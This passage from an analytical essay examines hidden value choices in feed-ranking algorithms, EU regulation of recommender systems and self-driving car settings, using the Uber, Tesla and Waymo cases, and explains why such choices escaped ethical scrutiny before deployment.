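- were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and inflation;
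- were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. Switching in either direction did not affect which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

The results conflict, at least on the surface.

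| Study | Change to the feed | When people answered | Feelings about the other party | Views on policy and events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets instead of the newest ones | Straight after each tweet | Colder | Not measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | During and after a week | Warmer | Not measured |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking switched off | Two weeks to three months later | No measurable change | No measurable change |
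| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off | About seven weeks later | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on | About seven weeks later | No measurable change | More conservative |

Timing may be part of the explanation, since irritation at a tweet can fade before a survey weeks later. Another part is that a chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed only the hostile posts. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

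Gauthier and colleagues offer a third explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed started following conservative activists whom it had shown them, and posts from those accounts would still appear if the feed were later made chronological. If so, the Meta experiment found no effect because its participants had already been using ranked feeds for years. This explanation fits the data well, but the finding depends on the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed. They had chosen an unusual setting, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners, users and ranking formulas.

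None of these experiments could detect the effect that worried the Polish parties. If politicians write angrier posts because the formula ranks them higher, people with chronological feeds read those posts too. Comparing the two groups would then show little difference, even if the ranking had made politics worse for both.

The evidence on wellbeing is thinner. Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing fewer hostile posts reduced people's anger by about 5 points out of 100 and their sadness by nearly 4 while they were scrolling, but found no lasting difference afterwards. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on wellbeing from either switch. These results are averages for adults, and the typical participant in the second study was about 50, so they can't rule out serious harm to a small number of teenagers. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer,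 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which TikTok's feed drew children who had watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal ones. Such research shows what the feed can do but doesn't measure how many children it harms.

### How feeds stayed out of the high-risk tier

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding social media recommender systems, which include the software that ranks feeds, to the AI Act's high-risk list. The proposal applied only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The final Act left these systems off the list.

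It kept a narrower entry, in point 8(b) of Annex III, for systems whose intended purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that general recommender systems "should not be classified as high-risk" even if they recommend political content and could in fact influence political opinions. It adds that a system's "actual result" after deployment is "immaterial". A system built to sway voters therefore stays high-risk even if it fails. Together, the two passages also mean that the entry doesn't cover a system that sways people without being built to do so.

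An app that uses AI to match voters with parties is therefore high-risk, even if it has 500 users and none of them changes their mind. Software that targets political adverts is also high-risk. X's main feed is not high-risk, although switching it on measurably changed people's opinions on several political issues.

The intention test is practical because a provider has to classify its system before launch, when it knows what the system is for but can only guess at the effects. Gauthier and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers and seven weeks to measure the effects of a feed that already existed. A test based on any possible political influence might also cover every news app. But effects become easier to judge after launch. Facebook had evidence about its new formula within a year, and under point 8(b) that evidence would still not have affected the tier.

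### Is the Digital Services Act a better home?

Defenders of the final text can reply that feeds are still regulated. The European Commission notes that AI systems built into very large platforms are subject to transparency and risk management duties under the Digital Services Act. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains the two main duties. Article 34 requires a platform to diligently assess the risks its design creates, including harm to elections, public debate and mental health. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.

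On paper, the Digital Services Act suits feeds better than the AI Act does. It covers unintended effects and directly addresses the design of recommender systems. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, whereas the AI Act's duties for listed uses don't start until December 2027. The AI Act's high-risk tier also wouldn't necessarily have required Facebook to explain why an angry reaction was worth five likes, just as it won't require the maker of tumour software to justify its false alarms.

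The enforcement record is less impressive. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and could be fined up to 6 per cent of its parent's global turnover. In July the Commission made further preliminary findings on TikTok's protection of minors. According to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), it made similar findings that month about the design of Facebook and Instagram, including their recommendation algorithms.

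The European Commission issued the finding most relevant to ranking on 6 November. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when that means a stream of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. This is close to examining an objective function, because the Commission objects to what happens when the ranking works as designed.

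More than three years after the duties began, all of these findings are still preliminary, and the companies can contest them. Dittmer argues that real change will require binding rules on design. The cases show that the Digital Services Act lets a regulator question a feed, which is more than the AI Act would do under point 8(b). So for the largest platforms, leaving feeds out of the high-risk tier was less serious than it first appears. Neither law requires smaller platforms to assess the risks of their feeds.

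These four findings also concern compulsive use, mental health and children, not politics. The goal in those areas is fairly uncontroversial, since hardly anyone wants a feed to worsen a teenager's depression. A regulator would find it much harder to settle whether a feed should give one political party more reach than another, and many people would not want a government body to try.

The Digital Services Act partly leaves that choice to users by requiring the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the option will do more for new users than for people who have used a ranked feed for years, because the accounts those people found through the ranked feed will still appear after they switch.

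## Which value choices are hidden in the settings of a self-driving car?

Lawmakers have long treated driving as dangerous, so a self-driving car gets much more official scrutiny than software that ranks a feed or sets a price. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls of unsafe vehicles and software, and states such as California require permits, which they can restrict. But most of this scrutiny concerns crashes and broken traffic rules. Engineers also choose how the car behaves when nothing has gone wrong, and many of those choices look like tuning, the routine adjustment of settings until the car drives well.

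### Four settings

A self-driving car's software needs a setting for the shortest gap in oncoming traffic that the car will turn across. If the setting is five seconds, oncoming drivers will sometimes have to slow down, while at eight seconds the drivers queueing behind the car will lose more time. Engineers can measure how each setting affects crashes and delays, but no measurement determines how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one crash.

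| Setting | More cautious choice | Who is safer | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap needed before turning | Wait for a longer gap | Oncoming drivers and the car's passengers | Passengers and drivers queueing behind |
| Evidence needed before braking | Brake when less certain | People in the car's path | Passengers and the driver behind, who may not stop in time |
| Distance from a cyclist | Leave more room | The cyclist | Oncoming drivers, or drivers stuck behind |
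| Minor traffic rules | Always obey them | The people the rule protects | Anyone the car holds up |

The braking setting is a threshold, like the one in software that looks for tumours. If the threshold is too low, the car will brake hard for every plastic bag and get hit from behind, but if the car brakes only when the evidence is certain, it will hit people. The driverless taxi company Waymo had to revise a setting of this kind in 2026. Stopping on a fast road for a shallow puddle is dangerous, but according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down without stopping on faster roads even when a lane seemed too flooded to cross.

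### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel, but software was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
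|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
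| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crossing, and its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road.

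Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 60 feet during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, and not just to make it less severe.

Discarding the record of her movement was an ordinary fault, which Uber later fixed, but setting the delay meant weighing one kind of error against another. Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed sudden braking. A shorter delay would have better protected people in the road, but perhaps put people in the car and behind it at greater risk.

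People could also disagree about how much protection a car owes to someone who crosses illegally, as the woman did under Arizona law. Some would say that pedestrians who ignore the signs accept the risk. Others would point out that the central reservation had a brick path that looked like a walkway, and that no one should die for crossing in the wrong place. But Uber's engineers seem to have designed the software without considering jaywalkers. Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that they debated how much protection to give them and decided against it.

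The settings were only part of the cause. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked what they were doing. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

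Arizona had no safety review for companies before they tested self-driving cars, and submitting a safety self-assessment to NHTSA was voluntary. Uber therefore didn't have to explain the one-second delay to any official before the car went on the road.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature to some customers testing its Full Self-Driving software. The feature let a car drive through a junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, even though every driver there has a stop sign. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla listed seven conditions for a rolling stop. Three of them were that the owner had switched the feature on, that the software detected no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

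Tesla agreed to disable the feature in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues".

The list of conditions suggests that Tesla's engineers had thought carefully about the risk, and plenty of human drivers do the same at empty junctions. But the feature saved the people in the car a few seconds and put anyone the sensors missed in more danger. Pedestrians had no say in whether the owner turned it on. That made the feature a value-laden choice, but NHTSA did not have to settle it, because traffic law already required a full stop. Fortune (2023) reports that Tesla recalled 362,758 cars a year later, partly because the software still didn't always stop completely.

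### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it designs its cars to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A new software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and some of them then calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The corrected version prioritizes staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way.

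Engineers had given the software two reasonable aims, but it prioritized the wrong one. Hardly anyone would defend that priority, so by the agreed-facts test this was a technical fault, even though it involved children's safety.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to reassure it about software updates. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools when children arrive and leave, until the company could be sure its cars would obey the law. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

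That comparison may well be right, but it covers pedestrians in general, and the district was worried about one group of children in one situation. A pause would have protected those children but inconvenienced passengers who wanted a ride at those hours. The NTSB has since investigated the Austin incidents, including one on 12 January 2026, after the recall.

### Waymo's exclusion from California's freeways

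On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another had appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused its freeway service everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

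Anyone would call driving into a construction site a fault, but the DMV's reasoning is more relevant to value choices. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering places where people were working, and it did not base the order on Waymo's overall crash rate. Road workers don't benefit from a passenger's faster trip to the airport, so a low overall crash rate is little comfort to them.

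### One lane, two defensible positions

All four cases involve a fault or a broken rule, which makes the value choice harder to isolate. In this invented example, everything works. A car with one occupant is passing a cyclist on a two-way road. The software can keep the car in the centre of its lane, or move it further from the cyclist and closer to oncoming traffic. The table gives each person's risk of serious injury per ten million passes.

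| Position | Cyclist | Occupant | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the lane | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Further from the cyclist | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Engineers who minimise the total risk will choose the centre position, where it is 6 in 10 million per pass rather than 7, while those who minimise the highest risk to any one person will choose the other position, where that risk is 4 in 10 million rather than 5. If a company's cars make 100 million such passes, the centre position injures 60 people, including 50 cyclists, and the other position injures 70 people, including 30 cyclists.

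The engineers could also give the cyclist's risk a weight, w, compared with the occupant's. The totals are then:

centre = 5w + 1

further away = 3w + 4

The second total is lower whenever w is more than 1.5. One reason to give the cyclist extra weight is that the occupant chose the car and benefits from the trip, while the cyclist does neither and endangers other people much less. A reason not to is that an injury is just as bad for an occupant, and the extra weight means ten more people get hurt.

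The car could instead stay behind the cyclist until the road is clear. That would probably lower both risks but delay everyone behind, so the engineers would have to decide how long the car should wait. Traffic law narrows the choice in some places. German drivers, for instance, must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in towns, but on a wide road a car could comply in either position.

### Ordinary driving and trolley problems

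Public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has mostly focused on dramatic cases. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends describe a discussion dominated by how to program cars for accidents and by "trolley cases", thought experiments in which somebody must choose who gets hurt, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

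The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks extreme situations distract from the difficult choices in ordinary traffic, such as how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing. In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he calls it a mistake to treat the ethics of crashes as a trolley problem, which is about what one person ought to do. The rules for a crossing affect everyone who uses the streets, so he thinks a city or society has to agree on them and balance the competing interests.

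Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* argues that even rare dilemmas happen often if people drive enough. By some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a dilemma that came up once in 12 billion miles would happen about 1,000 times a year. This is a fair reason for engineers to prepare for them. But a car may pass several cyclists in a single trip, and small differences in how it passes them could easily affect more people.

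In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), the transport researcher Noah Goodall proposed that engineers treat the ethics of driving as risk management and consider the probability and severity of every outcome, including in traffic where no crash is likely. In another essay, Goodall discussed a Google patent for choosing a car's position within its lane. A self-driving car between a large truck and a small car might move slightly towards the small car. Many human drivers do this, and it may reduce the total risk, but it puts the people in the small car in more danger only because their car is small.

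In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) present an algorithm that estimates the risk to each road user for every path the car might take. It then compares the paths using principles that include minimising the total risk, protecting whoever is worst off and treating people equally. They tested it in about 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

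A simplified version of their method shows how the weights can change the car's position. If the total risk and the highest individual risk count equally, the two lane positions tie, because 6 + 5 and 7 + 4 both make 11. If inequality, measured as the difference between the two people's risks, also counts, the centre scores 15 and the other position 12, so the car moves away from the cyclist. The algorithm's advantage is that anyone can read and dispute the weights, but somebody still has to choose them.

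An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. It forbade software to choose between accident victims by personal features such as age or sex. It accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, a goal that favours the centre of the lane. But it held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who aren't involved, which might favour the cyclist. It is unclear whether that rule applies, since cyclists are also part of the traffic and the commission was writing about unavoidable accidents.

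### What an 82 per cent improvement settles

Anyone who worries about these settings should also consider how much safer the cars already are than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports about 182 injury crashes, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

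Independent researchers have found much the same. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

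A better total could in principle hide a loss for one group. Waymo's own breakdown allows a partial check.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

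Pedestrians and cyclists gained at least as much as the average road user, so Waymo doesn't seem to have protected its passengers at their expense. Drivers behind Waymo's cars probably gained as well, even though rear-end crashes improved the least in the table and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Those figures might suggest that cautious braking shifts some risk to the drivers behind, but the institute's full study, *Rise of the machines*, found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven ones.

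If every group is safer than before, nobody can complain that the cars have made them worse off. At Waymo's rates, each million miles that humans drive instead of the cars leads to about three more injury crashes, so a rule that kept the cars off the road until everyone agreed on lane positions would hurt many people.

But the comparison with human drivers doesn't determine which of several safer settings a company should choose. Suppose a human driver would expose the cyclist in the lane example to a risk of 20 and the occupant to a risk of 10. Keeping to the centre would reduce the combined risk by 80 per cent, and moving away from the cyclist would reduce it by 77 per cent. Either position would make both people much safer, and the company could advertise either figure without explaining why it had preferred one person's safety to the other's.

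Waymo's figures are also limited because they count crashes rather than injured people. The benchmark covers ordinary streets, not freeways, so the 82 per cent figure is weak evidence about safety on the roads from which California excluded the company. The benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the standard set by human drivers far too low. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

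### Vehicle law and the AI Act

The AI Act can classify a car's software as high-risk without applying the high-risk duties to it. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission gives lane-assistance software as an example of a safety component, because a fault could steer the car into a collision. But only a few of the Act's articles apply to cars. These cover classification, later reviews of the Act and changes to other laws, but not the duties on risk management, data and human oversight. Instead, EU lawmakers told the Commission to take those duties into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

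Existing vehicle law partly addresses how risk is distributed. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles forbid the software to weigh people by personal characteristics when a risk to someone's life is unavoidable. They also forbid it to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. A manufacturer therefore couldn't sell a car that always put its own passengers first in an emergency.

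Both positions in the lane example would probably still be legal. One counts the cyclist and the occupant equally, and the other protects whoever is in more danger, so neither ranks the cyclist below the occupant. The same rules judge whether a vehicle's risk is reasonable largely by comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a human-driven vehicle. Both positions could pass this comparison of totals. As with the tumour software that is high-risk for another reason, a manufacturer could meet every safety requirement without explaining its choice.

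American recalls cover even less of this. The form that Tesla and Waymo filled in has a heading for the safety risk, "including crash, fire, death, injury", but none for who benefits from a feature and who bears the risk.

The argument that a self-driving car adopts society's compromises by obeying traffic law is convincing for stop signs and school buses. It is weaker for how much room to leave other road users, where the law often requires only reasonable care and leaves the rest to the driver. Millions of human drivers make that judgment differently, but a company makes it once for every car it runs and can change it overnight with an update.

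Regulators can make such choices themselves. The California DMV keeps certain driverless vehicles off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except when they need to reach the area where they are designed to operate. One reason it gives is to spare residential neighbourhoods and school zones, so it has decided in advance who should be protected from the traffic. California's 2026 rules also let police cite driverless cars for breaking traffic law, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. An officer can therefore cite a car for passing a cyclist too closely, but not for keeping to the centre of its lane when the law also allows other positions.

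## Why was the ethical weight missed before deployment?

Well before the public knew, someone at Facebook decided how many likes an angry reaction was worth, and someone at Uber decided how long a car should delay braking. At least six plausible explanations exist for why such choices got so little ethical scrutiny at the time, and most cases fit more than one.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose new traffic software makes some people in a city wait longer, adding an average of 20 seconds per trip over 3 million trips a day. How serious the delay looks depends on the unit of assessment.

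| What the assessor examines | Loss per day |
|---|---|
| One average trip | 20 seconds |
| The whole city | About 16,700 hours |
| One resident, if the same 5,000 people bear the whole loss | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Hardly anyone will notice the loss if it is spread evenly, while the city will hear about it on the first morning if it all falls on 5,000 residents. The cases in between are harder to detect. If those residents bear 1 per cent of the total, each loses two minutes a day, or about 12 hours a year, but an assessor who looks only at the average trip still sees a 20-second loss.

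The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a loss nobody notices can still be a harm. In the example that Sanchez describes, a thousand torturers each inflict agony on a different victim. In a second version, each torturer turns a dial that increases the current for all thousand victims by an imperceptible amount, and together they cause the same agony. Parfit held that the torturers in the second version act just as wrongly, although no victim can feel the difference that any one of them makes.

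Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that people shouldn't ignore such effects but calls Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable". Parfit's book treated ignoring the effects of what people do together as a mistake in moral mathematics. But in a later rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) concluded that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to those joint effects.

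That dispute is about many people who each contribute a little to a total. A company that sets one policy for 3 million trips is a single agent, so it is responsible for all 16,700 hours on either view.

It is harder to say how many small losses outweigh a few large ones. Some people hold that giving one person an extra year of life matters more than giving any number of others an extra minute. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's objection that choosing the year repeatedly would make everyone worse off. In a community of a million people who each get one turn at the extra year, everybody gains a year. Choosing the minutes every time would instead give everybody almost a million minutes, or about 1.9 years.

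The objection depends on people taking turns losing and saving time. If the same 5,000 residents lose time every day so that the same drivers can save it, the residents never get a turn to save time, and the objection gives them no reason to accept the loss.

Scale can also make an arbitrary rule matter more. An employer who rejects every CV laid out in two columns does those applicants little harm, because other employers will consider them. Some philosophers argue that such an employer doesn't wrong them, since nobody has a duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. But if most employers use software that learned the same quirk from the same data, the applicants may not find work anywhere. Each employer would see only one slightly poor hiring tool. A standard discrimination test could miss the problem too, because the rejected applicants needn't share a race or sex.

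### People who are missing from the metrics

Companies often improve a product by giving two versions to different users and comparing the results. A navigation company can compare two routing methods by trip time and by how many drivers keep using the app. Neither figure includes the effect on people who live along the route, so a change that doubles the traffic on their street can look the same as one that leaves traffic unchanged. Engineers who trust their usual measurements can therefore miss the harm to residents without ever deciding that residents are unimportant.

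If this explanation is right, companies should notice harm to their users sooner than harm to anyone else. Facebook's history fits this pattern. Its surveys showed within months that many users thought their feeds had got worse, but its figures on total activity couldn't show whether a protest movement had lost its audience.

Missing data explains Amazon's delivery map less well. The people it left out in Roxbury included paying subscribers, whose addresses the company had. Having people in the data is evidently not enough if nobody compares how different groups fare.

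### Business decisions and ethical ones

Calling a choice "tuning" or "optimisation" may also discourage people from asking who loses by it. Psychologists call the kind of decision a person thinks they are making a decision frame. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) found that weak penalties for not cooperating produced less cooperation than no penalties at all. Their second study suggested that this was because penalties led people to see the decision as a business one instead of an ethical one.

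The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes Tenbrunsel's finding that more than 94 per cent of people who saw a decision as ethical behaved ethically, compared with about 44 per cent of those who saw the same decision as business. But the 1999 research mostly recorded how people saw the decision rather than telling them how to see it. Someone who already plans to behave badly has a good reason to call the decision business, so these figures can't show that seeing it that way caused the behaviour.

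*It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2021) tested the causal claim by assigning frames at random. In the first experiment, 219 people watched one of three adverts or none. They then decided how to split an imaginary $87 with a stranger and what total to report to them. The stranger knew only that the pot held between $5 and $90.

| What people watched | Average amount by which they misstated the pot |
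|---|---|
| An advert about productivity at work | $15.25 |
| An advert about helping children communicate | $5.76 |
| A general advert | $19.25 |
| Nothing | $16.09 |

The ethical advert made people more honest, but the business advert had no measurable effect compared with the general advert or no advert. People may treat such decisions as business unless something prompts them to think otherwise. In a second experiment, which used pictures of banknotes and the Ten Commandments, the business group again lied more, by about $9, but the difference was only marginally significant.

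A later experiment is more relevant to engineers. People prompted to think about ethical decisions lied by an average of $5.45, but those who also had to write down the costs and benefits to themselves before making an offer lied by an average of $22.88. Asking people in the business group to think about the stranger as well as themselves made them more honest.

These experiments support part of the original idea, but Tenbrunsel worked on both sets, so they are not an independent replication. Related research also gives reason for caution. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming* (Lodder, Ong and colleagues, 2019) combined 246 experiments on whether reminders of money change how people think and behave. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, but there were signs that successful experiments were more likely to be published. In *Do subtle reminders of money change people's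 political views?* (2015), four large replication attempts produced an average effect of 0.03, which is practically zero.

Lying to a stranger also differs from overlooking a value choice, because people know that lying raises an ethical question. In the case closest to such an oversight, a team replaced car dealers' decisions with a credit-score cut-off and never explicitly debated the ethics of either method.

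The Volkswagen case shows how hard it is to tell whether people sincerely see a problem as technical or call it that as an excuse. The company's chief executive, Matthias Mueller, described software that cheated emissions tests as a technical problem. When asked about ethics, he replied, "I cannot understand why you say that," according to Rees and colleagues. He may have been sincere, but a company in legal trouble also has good reason to call the problem technical.

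### Who pays for a higher tier

A provider that classifies its own product has to pay for the strict duties if it chooses the high-risk tier. Suppose the duties cost c, the fine for wrongly choosing a lower tier is F, and the chance of being caught is p. A provider that cares only about money will choose the lower tier whenever:

p × F < c

If the higher tier's duties cost €200,000 and the fine is €2 million, the lower tier is cheaper as long as the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. Many providers also care about their reputation or obeying the law. But Tenbrunsel and Messick give some reason to worry that a weak penalty encourages this kind of calculation.

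Officials also have incentives, often to rate risks higher rather than lower. Black and Baldwin report that divisions of a regulator may "bid up" their own risks to get more resources, and that an agency that charges high-risk firms higher fees may gain by putting more firms in that category. An interview in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* adds that regulators can also rate risks higher because they fear something going wrong on their watch. Some officials instead lower a rating because they are reluctant to intervene.

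Incentives to choose a low tier may help explain why American agencies relabelled some systems around a deadline, although the agencies' motives are unclear. These incentives can't explain most of the older cases. Facebook didn't have to choose a tier when it changed its ranking in 2018, and neither did Uber when it tested cars in Tempe. For Facebook, a better explanation is the broader incentive to protect engagement, which a wider fix might have reduced.

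### Before and after a system spreads

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that technologies keep changing early on, and that their effects become evident only after people deploy them widely and build other things around them.

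This explains navigation apps well, because a trial with a hundred drivers would have shown that they got home sooner, but not what happens when thousands follow the same advice.

The second half of the dilemma fits software less well. Facebook changed a number to stop rewarding angry reactions, and Waymo can update all its cars at once. The changes other people make in response are harder to undo. Publishers had already adapted to Facebook's formula, and people on X still followed accounts they had found through its ranked feed.

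Collingridge also did not think that early ignorance made control hopeless. As Genus and Stirling read him, knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when nobody knows how the particular technology will work. Leonia's drivers were taking shortcuts to the bridge decades before Waze existed. Someone who knew that could have suspected that an app for avoiding jams would send more cars down side streets, even if they couldn't predict which streets or how many cars.

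### How regulators watch low risks

A low rating also affects how closely regulators watch afterwards. Black and Baldwin surveyed staff at environmental regulators in Britain and Ireland and found that they generally used the same methods for low-risk sites as for high-risk ones, but less often or less intensively. The staff thought their agencies were generally good at spotting changes in risk, but many found it very challenging and said it often took a complaint to alert them.

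Black and Baldwin distinguish sites that couldn't do much harm from sites that are safe only because somebody manages them well. They also separate stable risks from those that may change or accumulate. Many routing and pricing decisions carry risks that accumulate, like those from milking parlour effluent.

Noise and smells pose a similar problem in environmental regulation. They do little environmental damage and may fall outside the regulator's legal remit, but people who live with them expect somebody to act. Residents with new traffic outside their homes are in much the same position.

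There is a good case for paying less attention to low risks. Black and Baldwin cite evidence that inspections can have little effect on whether firms comply, and that longer gaps between inspections make very little difference. Relying on complaints may be sensible for a septic tank, because the neighbours can smell it, but it works much less well for prices and delivery areas. An Instacart shopper saw only one price, and an Amazon customer saw only whether one postcode qualified, so neither could complain about a pattern until somebody collected the data.

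### Were these problems foreseen?

All six explanations apply equally well to many products that never caused trouble. A spam filter also makes millions of small decisions, and its maker measures little beyond its users' satisfaction. The cases here are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often these mechanisms lead to harm.

Warnings are especially easy to misread after the event. Suppose companies launch 1,000 systems and 50 of them cause serious trouble. Staff had raised concerns about 40 of those 50, but also about 360 of the other 950. A historian who studies only the failures will find a warning in 80 per cent of them and wonder why nobody listened. But for a manager who heard a concern before launch, the chance of serious trouble was only 10 per cent, because just 40 of the 400 systems that had raised concerns went on to cause it. Hindsight bias makes this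 worse, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

With that caution, the cases can be sorted by what people seem to have known before the controversy.

| Case | Evidence from before the controversy | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Routing:** Boston's school start times | Researchers described the competing aims and a committee voted on the policy | Raised and debated |
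| **Routing:** navigation apps in Leonia | Drivers had cut through for decades, but accounts of the dispute mention no early warning about apps | Apparently unforeseen |
| **Routing:** Amazon's delivery areas | Amazon said it did not consider race | Apparently not examined |
| **Pricing:** Uber's fares in Sydney | Uber had agreed to limit emergency fares in New York five months earlier | Known but not acted on there |
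| **Pricing:** Instacart's tests | Instacart told retailers that shoppers were unaware and the price changes negligible | Known but treated as minor |
| **Ranking:** Facebook's reaction weights | An employee warned early on about favouring controversial posts | Raised but not acted on for years |
| **Ranking:** Twitter's uneven amplification of parties | Nothing suggests that anyone intended it | Apparently unforeseen |
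| **Driving:** Tesla's rolling stops | Engineers set seven conditions for the feature | Considered and accepted |
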